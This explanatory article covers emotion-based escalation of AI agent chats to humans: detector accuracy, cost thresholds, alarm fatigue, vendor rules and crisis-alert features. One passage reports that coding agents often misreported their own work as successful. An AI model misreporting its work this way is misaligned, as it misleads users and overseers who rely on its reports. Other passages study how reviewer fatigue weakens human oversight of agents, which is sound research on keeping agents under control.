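# User emotional signals as triggers for human oversight of AI agents

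## What an emotional trigger is and how it brings in a human

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user, such as answering questions, looking up orders, booking appointments or writing code. Companies that deploy agents often keep people available for conversations the agent cannot finish. Passing a conversation or a decision to one of these people is called escalation. An emotional trigger is a rule for escalating when software classifies the user as frustrated, angry or distressed.

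The idea is older than today's agents. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a model to identify when a chatbot in an online sales chat should hand the conversation to a person. One of the model's inputs was a score for how positive or negative each message was.

### From a curt message to a person

In an invented example, a customer writes to a clothing shop's agent, "Hi, the app says my jacket came yesterday but it isn't here, and I need it by Friday. Could you find out where it went?" The agent replies with a link to the tracking page. The customer explains that the tracking page is wrong. The agent apologises and sends the same link. The customer writes, "No. Where is it."

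Most people would guess from that last message that the customer is losing patience, even though it contains no insult or complaint about the service. An emotional trigger is an attempt to get software to infer the same thing and act on it.

The chain starts with a signal, meaning anything the customer gives off that the software can record. Here the signal is in the words. The customer has dropped the greeting and cut their messages from twenty-five words to four. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, found similar curtness in English ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Some dissatisfied messages were easier to detect when the software compared them with the same user's previous message. These messages had shifted more in style and averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that stood out under every comparison.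 One user, who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, answered the agent's draft with "SHORTER".

On a phone call, the signal could also be in the user's voice. It can also be in behaviour, such as hanging up or repeating a request.

Next, software called the detector turns the signal into an emotion label or a score. Suppose it gives the jacket chat 0.7 for frustration, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shop has set a threshold of 0.6, so the chat escalates. Where to put the threshold depends on the cost of a missed customer and of a worker's time. The system then takes an action, in this case transferring the chat to a worker, who reads it and rings the courier.

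*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written company policies into automatic checks, contains a usable test of whether an agent's reply connects the user with a human. A live transfer counts, as does a support ticket that a specialist will handle, a notice that a person will get in touch, or a direct link to a live chat with a person. An apology does not count, and neither does a phone number that the customer has to call.

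### Rescuing a task and protecting a person

In the jacket chat, someone needs to rescue a task. Companies also use detectors to protect users who may be in danger, such as someone who tells a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves. People often confuse the two purposes, probably because both begin with software that flags negative emotion, but different people have to handle them. A service worker can trace a parcel or approve a refund but isn't trained to judge whether someone is at risk of suicide, while a reviewer with that training has no way to find the jacket.

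They also run at different speeds. The shop has perhaps a few minutes before the customer gives up. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a slower process. Automated monitoring flags possible talk of self-harm, and specially trained people review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, before anyone alerts a contact the user has chosen. An hour is too long for the jacket customer and may also be too long for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

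A single "distress" score used for both purposes would therefore send angry shoppers to the risk reviewers. Worse, it could send a person in danger to a worker who handles refunds.

### Four routes to a human

An emotional trigger is one of several ways to bring a human into a conversation. An outcome-based trigger escalates on evidence about the task, such as a failed step, a repeated request, high uncertainty or a risky action. In the jacket chat, it could have fired one message earlier, when the customer had to explain the same problem again. The customer could also have asked for a human, or a supervisor watching the chat could have stepped in on their own judgement.

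Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, counted most of these routes in a working system on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. One algorithm monitored the customers' language for frustration. Another looked for requests that had drifted beyond what the agent could handle. Human workers supervised the chats and could take over whenever they saw fit. The count covers 11,069 chats that the agent handled:

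| What brought in the human | Share of chats |
|---|---|
| Technical trigger (request beyond the agent's abilities) | 44.1% |
| Emotional trigger | 8.6% |
| Supervisor's own judgement | 12.3% |
| Nothing: the agent finished alone | 35.0% |

The 8.6% probably understates the role of emotion, because supervisors often stepped in at early signs of frustration, before either algorithm had reacted. The table also has no separate line for customers who asked for a person. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) found that real users of a booking and reception system often asked explicitly for a human, but that such requests were almost absent from a standard research dataset of staged, crowdsourced conversations.

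Emotional and outcome-based triggers overlap more than the table shows. A repeated request is evidence that the task is failing, but it is also one of the most common ways users show annoyance, so it could set off either kind of trigger. Emotional triggers are meant to estimate the state of the user, while outcome-based triggers are meant to estimate the state of the task.

The human's role after an escalation also varies. In a takeover, the agent stops and the worker takes full responsibility for the chat, as happened on Taobao. In a review during the conversation, the agent continues while a person reads along and decides whether to step in.

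Review afterwards works on stored conversations. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes one such system, built at Amazon. A language model scans old conversations for signs such as corrections, rephrasing and negative sentiment, and returns a yes-or-no verdict with a confidence score. Conversations that score above a threshold, or that contain a plain failure such as a tool error, go to a second model that looks for the cause. A third model proposes a repair, for example to an outdated help article, and a human decides whether to approve it. This process would not find the jacket, but it might stop the agent from sending the next customer the same useless link.

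### What the detector is looking for

"Emotion" covers several things a detector might measure, and a detector that does well on one can do badly on another. Sentiment, also called valence, is how positive or negative a text is. An emotion category is a more specific label, such as anger, sadness or fear. There is no agreed list of categories. *The Impacts of Sentiments and Tones in Community-Generated Issue Discussions* (2021) uses eight that an earlier study derived from customer-service conversations on Twitter, including "frustrated", which is separate from "sad", "anxious" and "impolite".

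The emotion category gives a fair idea of the sentiment but does not fully determine it. *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026) found that in tweets with a single emotion label, the label accounted for about 73% of the variation in sentiment scores in English, 63% in Spanish and 58% in Arabic.

Frustration is narrower still. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues follow the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz in defining it as the emotional state that results when an obstacle prevents a person from satisfying a need. It therefore depends on the person's situation as much as their tone. In one of their examples, a user can only come to an appointment after 6 p.m. because of work, but the booking system misses this and offers the next free slot. The user is frustrated, yet the exchange contains no negative words for a sentiment model to detect. A message can also be very negative without the user being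 frustrated with the agent. A traveller who writes that their father has died and they need to cancel a flight may be content with how the agent is handling it.

A detector may also reproduce an observer's view of an emotion rather than the user's own. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion the speaker is trying to convey, and the emotion a listener perceives. Mohammad says machines can never infer someone's true emotional state, though they may pick up a small, useful part of it. Many detectors learn from labels that outsiders attached to other people's messages, and Saito and colleagues cite several studies in which such labels often didn't match what the users felt. A high frustration score therefore often means that the message resembles messages that annotators labeled as frustrated.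 Such a detector has particular trouble with quiet distress, which is distress or dissatisfaction that the user feels but does not plainly express.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 chats a day, and 180 of them, including the jacket chat, need a person. That 18% is the base rate, meaning how common the condition is before any detector runs. The figure is realistic for mild dissatisfaction. In Saito and colleagues' English data, 17.8% of user messages came straight after a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. Suppose also that the emotional trigger escalates 200 chats, and 120 of those need a person.

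- **Recall** is the share of chats needing a human that the trigger catches: 120 of 180, or 67%.
- **Precision** is the share of escalated chats that did need a human: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of chats not needing a human that escalate anyway: 80 of 820, or about 10%.

If the detector had scored the jacket chat at 0.5, the chat would be among the 60 misses. Recall would be lower but precision would look no worse, which is why neither number means much alone. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' company was using a list of swear words, insults and openly negative terms to flag frustrated users. On their test conversations, everyone the list flagged was frustrated (100% precision), but it missed nearly all the frustrated users (1% recall).

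Precision depends heavily on the base rate, even when the detector and its threshold stay the same. Suppose the recall and false positive rate are the same as in the example, but only 10 chats in 1,000 need a person, which is closer to what a detector for users in danger would face. The trigger catches about 7 of them and wrongly escalates about 97 others, so precision drops from 60% to roughly 6%.

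If the right moment for a handoff is the sixth message and the system acts at the fifth, it scores zero on F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. Liu and colleagues thought this was too harsh for customer service, where a slightly early handoff does little damage, so they designed a score that gives the same decision between 0.61 and 0.95, depending on how much leeway the evaluator allows.

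All of these numbers also depend on what counts as a correct escalation. A detector can be right that a customer is annoyed when the agent is about to solve the problem anyway. That counts as a hit if the detector is scored on frustration, but as a false alarm if it is scored on whether the chat needed a human. Studies of detectors mostly report how well they detect frustration, while the shop's staffing bill depends on whether the chats needed a human.

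### The case for reading emotion

Despite these difficulties, one reason to prefer an emotional trigger to a check on the task is that users often react to replies in the conversation itself, where software can read their reactions without a survey. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the opening request in about a hundred conversations with chatbots. More than half of these messages contained feedback on the previous reply. Most of the feedback was negative, with users rephrasing, correcting or asking for what was missing. Ratings are much scarcer, and on Taobao only 17% of chats received one.

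The signal can also be used without defining success in advance. Users react to an agent's work on tasks where a shop can write down what success means, such as locating a parcel, and on tasks where nobody can, such as writing a good cover letter or a helpful explanation.

One argument for emotional triggers is that users notice failures nobody thought to check for. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for places where the developer pushed back, and found 16,118 episodes of the agent going wrong. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, such as whether it had succeeded. An outcome-based trigger that relied on the agent's own report would have missed those cases.

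Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this more directly by giving language models real replies that users had objected to and asking for improved versions, with and without showing them the user's objection. As judged by another model, the larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the objection and 89% with it. The smaller model went from 26% to 53%.

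These studies make a good case for listening to users, but a weaker one for measuring their emotions. They recorded feedback, and a calm "that's the wrong file" carries as much information as an angry one. Pushback is also a poor sign that a person needs to step in. Tang and colleagues cite a finding that users of coding agents push back in 41% of turns, but *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that 87.5% of the sessions in the same dataset earned a success rating of 50 or higher. Much of that pushback came from experienced users correcting details on the way to a result they wanted. Tang and colleagues' episodes also exclude developers who silently discarded the agent's code or fixed it themselves.

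## Theory: when an emotional alert is worth a person's time

### The threshold rule

A simple rule shows how the jacket shop should weigh a missed customer against a worker's time when it sets its threshold. Let p be the probability that a chat needs a human, B the benefit of a human stepping into a chat that does need one, and C the cost of the reviewer's time. The shop pays C for every chat it escalates but gets B only from the chats that needed help. On average an escalation is therefore worth p × B − C, and it pays when

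p × B > C, or equivalently p > C / B.

Suppose a worker's time costs a shop £4 per chat, and bringing in a worker saves £20 in refunds and lost custom when the chat needs a person. Escalating is worthwhile if the chance that a chat needs a person is above 4/20, or 20%. The shop should therefore escalate a chat with a 25% chance, even though three out of four such chats would have been fine without a worker.

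Medicine has an older version of the rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic form, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the shop, B is £16 (£20 minus the worker's £4) and H is £4, so the threshold is again 20%.

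DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derived the same threshold for AI agents. An agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of human labour divided by the cost of an error. They also proved that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of that chance, whether upward or downward, raises the expected cost. The eight language models they tested did not share a threshold. One tended to act on its own once it had about a 53% chance of being right, while two others tended to hand over even near-certain decisions.

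Bias matters for emotional triggers because a frustration score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the chat needs a person. To find that chance, p, the shop would have to send workers a random sample of chats at each score and count how many needed a person. If only 15% of the chats scoring 0.6 needed one, a threshold of 0.6 would be too low for a shop whose costs justify an alert only when p is at least 20%.

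### Why a crisis justifies a lower threshold

When someone may be in danger, C rises somewhat because the reviewer needs special training, but B rises enormously. In an invented example, if a review costs £50 and reaching a person in time is worth £50,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%. The £50,000 figure is surely too low for a life.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues used real US health-care costs to calculate the precision needed in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel's summary of the results in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), safety planning with a follow-up phone call is cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% (about one in 1,400) would die by it. Cognitive behavioural therapy costs more, so it needs a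 precision of 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths.

A false alarm can also hurt the person it concerns. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that low precision may be acceptable when the label does no harm and the help has other benefits. Showing a helpline number fits that description fairly well, but calling the user's mother doesn't, so the call should have a higher threshold, even for the same detector and user.

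Other researchers think the models are too weak to use. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and concluded that the algorithms are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. More than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide had been classified as low-risk. The problem is decades old. In a 1983 study cited in *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017), 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives. Spittal and colleagues would instead assess the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm.

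The cost-effectiveness argument addresses the complaint about false alarms but not the one about misses. A cheap phone call may be worth making to a thousand people who don't need it, but it doesn't help the people nobody flagged. The accuracy figures may not apply to chatbots, because they come from models that mostly predict behaviour months ahead from health records, while a chat detector works on what someone is writing now.

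### Precision and the base rate

The threshold rule needs a probability, and for a trigger as a whole the nearest thing is its precision. Three numbers determine it:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If 5% of 10,000 conversations need a human, a trigger with 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 300 of the 500 that do and wrongly escalates 950 of the other 9,500. Its precision is 300 out of 1,250, or 24%, so the trigger is worth using if catching one conversation that needs a human is worth more than the time it takes to review a little over four.

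If the base rate is 0.1%, 10 of 10,000 conversations need a human. The same trigger catches 6 of them and wrongly escalates 999 others. Precision falls to 0.6%, so catching one conversation that needs a human has to be worth about 168 reviews. Raising precision back to 24% without losing recall would mean cutting the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.2%.

Real base rates for crises are about this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

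Precision is an average over all alerts, so it can hide how poor the alerts added by a lower threshold are. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* describes a model that predicts suicidal behaviour among patients with multiple sclerosis from their health records. At one threshold, it caught 19 of the 52 patients who went on to show such behaviour, with 751 false alerts. A lower threshold caught 33, with 1,502 false alerts, or about 54 more false alerts for each additional patient caught. Lowering it again caught 47, with about 172 more false alerts for each additional patient, yet overall precision only fell from roughly 2% to 1%.

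The same calculation applies when the reviewer is an AI. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked other systems' work, half of it flawed. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done prevented 7 misses but added 105 false alarms per 1,000 items. That trade is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### What emotion adds to the outcome

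A company that already checks whether tasks succeed needs to know what an emotional trigger would add. There are four cases:

| | User upset | User calm |
|---|---|---|
| **Task failed** | Both triggers can catch it. | Only the outcome check can catch it. |
| **Task succeeded** | The emotional trigger may fire, usually wrongly. | Neither should fire. |

When a task has visibly failed and the user is angry about it, the anger mostly confirms what the outcome check already found, though it might help a worker decide which chat to open first. The emotional trigger is no use when the user stays calm, however bad the failure is.

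When a task succeeds but the user is upset, the result is harder to interpret. The cause may lie outside the chat, as with the bereaved traveller, or the agent may have misreported a failure as a success. A person in danger may also get a good answer to a homework question. Checking that answer does almost nothing to protect them, because most of the evidence that they are in danger is in what they write about their state.

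Under the threshold rule, an emotional signal is useful only if it moves p across C/B. If a failed payment already puts p at 70% and the threshold is 20%, learning that the customer is furious doesn't change the decision to escalate.

### Combining two triggers

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and fails at 100 of them, and every failure needs a human. The emotional trigger catches 40 of the failures and the outcome check catches 70. Each also fires on 5% of the 900 successes, which is 45 false alerts. If their errors are independent, so that one trigger's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, the tasks divide like this:

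| What fires | Failed tasks | Successful tasks | Chance that the task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both triggers | 28 | 2 | 93% |
| Outcome check only | 42 | 43 | 50% |
| Emotional trigger only | 12 | 43 | 22% |
| Neither | 18 | 812 | 2% |

Escalating when either trigger fires catches 82 failures with about 88 false alerts. Requiring both catches only 28, with about 2 false alerts. The choice between them depends on the last column. A task with an emotional alert alone has a 22% chance of having failed, just above the shop's 20% threshold, so the shop should escalate on either trigger. If workers' time became twice as expensive, the threshold would rise to 40%, and the shop should escalate on the outcome check and ignore the emotional trigger. Requiring both makes sense only when the threshold is above 50%.

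Real errors probably aren't independent. A customer who has to repeat a request may set off both triggers, while one who believes a false "your refund is on its way" sets off neither. If the outcome check's 70 failures include all 40 that the emotional trigger catches, escalating on either still catches just 70, and the emotional trigger adds only false alerts. At the other extreme, if the emotional trigger tends to catch what the outcome check misses, the two together could catch all 100.

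False alerts can overlap too, since a long, complicated chat that ends well might set off both triggers. If both always fired wrongly on the same 45 successes, requiring both would leave all 45 false alerts instead of cutting them to 2. A company therefore can't work out the value of a second trigger from separate accuracy figures. It has to run both triggers on the same chats and count the overlap. The sums here also assume that error rates are equal for all groups of users and that nobody acts angry to reach a human faster. Both assumptions are doubtful.

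### The cost of delay

B shrinks while the system waits for clearer evidence. In the jacket chat, suppose there is a 40% chance that the customer needs a person when they first explain that the tracking page is wrong. A rescue is still worth £20, so escalating gains £8 on average for £4 of a worker's time. By the time they write "No. Where is it.", the chance has risen to 70% and the benefit has dropped to £15, so the average gain is slightly higher, at £10.50. An hour later the customer has bought another jacket elsewhere and sends a furious complaint. The chance that the agent has failed is now 95%, but a worker can save perhaps £3, so escalating gains about £2.85 on average, which is less than the £4 of time it takes.

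Emotional triggers tend to come late because frustration is a reaction to an obstacle, so it usually shows after something has gone wrong. An outcome check can also be late. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a rule that escalates after 20 attempts. Under that rule, a stuck task that should take 5 attempts isn't escalated until the twentieth. The book suggests escalating when progress has stalled for the last fifth of the task's budget.

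*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold that moves as the task proceeds, for a junior AI agent that can hand over to a more reliable senior one. The junior should hand over when its confidence in finishing correctly is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

where q is the senior's chance of getting it right, γ the cost of handing over, L the loss from a wrong result, and (T − t)κ the cost of the steps the junior still has to run. Suppose the senior is right 95% of the time, a handover costs a tenth of L, and each of 20 steps costs 0.5% of L. The junior should hand over at the start if it is less than 95% confident, but near the end only if it is less than 85% confident. The formula doesn't include a customer's fading patience. Adding that would work like a higher cost per step and favour handing over even earlier.

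Acting early also has a drawback. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a paper on warnings for drivers, notes that an early warning is more likely to prove false because the danger may pass by itself. Similarly, many annoyed customers would have got their answer in the agent's next message, without human help.

### Alarm fatigue

The threshold rule assumes that every alert places the same burden on reviewers and that every reviewer is equally attentive. But frequent false alarms can make people slower or less willing to respond. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this happens in safety-related work, where designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, most alarms turn out to be false, and operators stop trusting them. This is a problem for crisis detection, where the threshold rule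 leads to similarly low thresholds.

Hospitals have some of the most direct measurements of how needless alarms affect response times. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. On the general ward, only 1% of the alarms about a patient's condition called for any action. Nurses took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond when the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when it had produced 80 or more. The median hardly changed, at 9.8 minutes after few needless alarms and 8.3 after many, but the slow responses got much slower. The time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms rose from 17.8 to 57.6 minutes. The study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were, so alarm fatigue is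 only one possible explanation.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than a million electronic reminders to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit, and fell further when reminders about the same patient were repeated. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over the following months, although only six reminders were suitable for that test. If the same holds for chats, sending a reviewer five alerts about one angry customer may make them more likely to ignore alerts than a heavy caseload would.

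The evidence from driving is more mixed. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received one false alarm moved over more slowly the next time, but a second false alarm made no further difference. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

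People who supervise AI agents show similar signs. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people reviewing code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The researchers couldn't rule out that these changes happened because the agents' code improved. Some users give up reviewing entirely. In 80 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

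In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as more actions are escalated. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, the safest policy escalated 64% of them and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the exact figures mean little, but if a reviewer tires fast enough, escalating everything will let more dangerous actions through than escalating selectively.

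The threshold rule can account for this if C includes how much each alert worsens the handling of later ones. That raises the threshold most for teams already close to their limit. A trigger that selects cases better can also reduce the review load without allowing more failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

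## Deployed systems and the law on reading users' emotions

Under the threshold rule, a high score brings in a person. Some deployed systems work that way, but others only record the score so that the company can see how its product is doing. A system that brings in a person has to be right about the individual user, while one that only records scores can miss most unhappy users and still be useful, as long as it misses about the same share every month.

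### A frustration counter in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent. The independent developer Alex Kim described the contents the same day in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026). One file searched every user message for signs of frustration, using a regular expression, which matches text against a fixed pattern, rather than a language model.

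A reader posted what appears to be the full pattern under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026). The pattern matches abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", various swear words and insults, and phrases such as "this sucks", "so frustrating" and "screw this". It also matches "horrible" and "awful" in any context, so a polite request to tidy up "this horrible function" would count as frustration. Another reader pointed out that "wtf! It is working!" would also count.

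A match has little immediate effect. In an interview for Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Kim called the signal "a product health metric" that doesn't change the model's behaviour or responses. It shows whether users are getting more or less frustrated from one release to the next. Kim also thought the crude method was sensible, because matching text costs almost nothing, while running a language model on every message would be expensive.

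Anthropic didn't answer Scientific American's request for comment, but Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the purpose in a public reply to another developer. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* quotes Cherny as calling the matches one of the signals the team uses to tell whether people are having a good experience. The team plots the matches on a dashboard. The same developer found a separate feature for Anthropic's own employees, which responds to frustration by inviting them to share their transcript. This is closer to an emotional trigger because a colleague may then read the conversation, but the employee decides whether to share it.

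Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that keyword lists catch very few frustrated users, but a dashboard can still use them to track changes in frustration. If the list catches 2% of frustrated messages and frustration doubles after a bad release, the number of matches should double too. The comparison fails when the mix of users changes. For example, a wave of new customers writing in Japanese would lower the match rate even if users were just as frustrated as before.

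### Rules that customer service vendors publish

Customer service software is more likely to bring in a human. Intercom sells businesses an agent called Fin, and *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* lists three situations in which Fin escalates by default: when a customer clearly asks for a human, when a customer is stuck in a loop, and when Fin "detects strong frustration or anger". In the third case, Fin may first try to solve the problem, and then it usually offers a human instead of transferring the chat outright. If the customer's next message would trigger another offer, Fin transfers the chat immediately.

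A business can make Fin more sensitive by writing a rule that hands over every chat whose sentiment Fin classifies as "Negative", or by giving an instruction in plain English. One of Intercom's sample instructions is to escalate immediately if the customer expresses irritation or disappointment, or uses words like "ridiculous". But Intercom advises against generic instructions such as "escalate if the customer is upset" unless a handover is always the right outcome. It warns that broad instructions sharply increase escalations, and that most customers accept the offer of a human even when Fin could have solved their problem.

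This is the case from the theory in which the user is upset but the agent is succeeding, so the advice is plausible. Intercom also has a financial reason to give it, because it bills businesses for the conversations Fin resolves, and conversations that a worker takes over don't count as resolved by Fin.

Google Cloud's product alerts a supervisor, who can watch many conversations at once. Software scores each customer message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the business sets the threshold for an alert. The sample rule in Google Cloud's *User guide* sends an alert when the score falls below −0.01, which is barely negative. A business that copied this rule would probably alert its supervisors to almost every complaint. Other sample rules combine sentiment with a second check on the conversation. One requires both conditions to be met, and another requires only one of them. Google wrote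 that guide for monitoring human workers, but its *User guide* for AI agents uses the same kinds of rules.

The software also has a "pure monitoring mode", which sends out every score but no alerts, so some companies can use the detector only for measurement while others use it to call in a person. A business could also use this mode to find the right threshold before it turns on alerts.

Smaller vendors have made different choices. Charles, which sells software for messaging customers, escalates only when negative sentiment "persists for a defined period". This avoids escalating over a single curt message, but it would also have made the jacket customer wait longer. BIK doesn't let businesses turn off its sentiment rule, on the grounds that customers should always be able to reach a human.

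This documentation offers little evidence that the rules work. Neither Intercom's guide nor Google's gives its detector's recall, precision or false positive rate. Fin's reports let a business count the escalations logged as "User is frustrated", but the count doesn't show how many of those customers needed a human worker. Intercom gives no figures for its claim about unnecessary handovers. The strongest public evidence on a working system comes from Taobao, where researchers had access to the chats.

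### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the crisis feature that launched in May 2026, works in five steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept, and the feature stays off unless they do.
2. Automated monitoring looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. The launch announcement referred to self-harm more broadly, while the current help page refers only to suicide.
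3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Under the current rules, OpenAI sends no conversation to the feature's reviewers unless the user has received this notice.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the case, with a target of under an hour, and OpenAI sends no alert without this review.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message with the user's name. It mentions that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no transcript or other details of the chat.

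The third step lets the user call the contact first, or at least know what to expect. The message also tells the contact that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe and that the system may have misread the conversation.

OpenAI hasn't shown how many people this feature reaches. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The NPR reporter, an existing user, had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had several others. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see it either. When the colleague asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot first suggested they were thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations.

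Enrolment limits recall even with a perfect detector. If one in twenty people at risk had named a contact, no alert could be sent for the other nineteen, who may be the people who most need one. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a chatbot could get them past that belief. But in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who live with suicidal thoughts wanted the option to name a contact, provided they could set it up while thinking clearly.

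### Alerts to parents

OpenAI announced an older system, parental alerts, in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Software would look for signs that a teenager was thinking of self-harm, and trained people would review each case before contacting the parents. OpenAI accepted that some alarms would be false but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) extended the alerts to accounts that the company closes over violence, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) extended them to eating disorders.

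Consent for parental alerts works differently from consent for Trusted Contact. A teenager must agree to link accounts with a parent, but the alerts are then on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not promise on that page to warn the teenager before a reviewer looks at the conversation. Parents get a brief description of the concern but no transcript. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

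The best outside test, in *ChatGPT for Teens* by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, found serious gaps in parental alerts. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

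The testers also ran much longer tests over several weeks. Before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, they sent 990 prompts from a 13-year-old's account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for directing the child to crisis help. Two alerts arrived, the first three hours after the first crisis-level message and the second three days after it. After the launch, the testers sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that called for crisis help, and again received two alerts, both within an hour. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, which makes it harder for a parent to judge how urgent the problem is.

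All 251 prompts came from one imaginary child, and a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about the same crisis, so the two alerts they triggered shouldn't be read as a recall of 1%. The new accounts are stronger evidence, because the testers tried four personas, each on several accounts, and no parent received an alert.

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on a message's severity. That may be right, but the new accounts were also on the free tier, while the long-running ones had paid subscriptions. OpenAI told the testers that alerts take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked. That delay could explain why some accounts produced no alerts, but not those that had been linked for longer. An outsider also can't tell whether the detector missed the conversations that produced no alert or reviewers saw them and decided against sending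 one.

OpenAI told Tech Times UK that the delay comes from checking that the adult is the parent (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). It has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media has tested mental health apps for teenagers that responded faster, with a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

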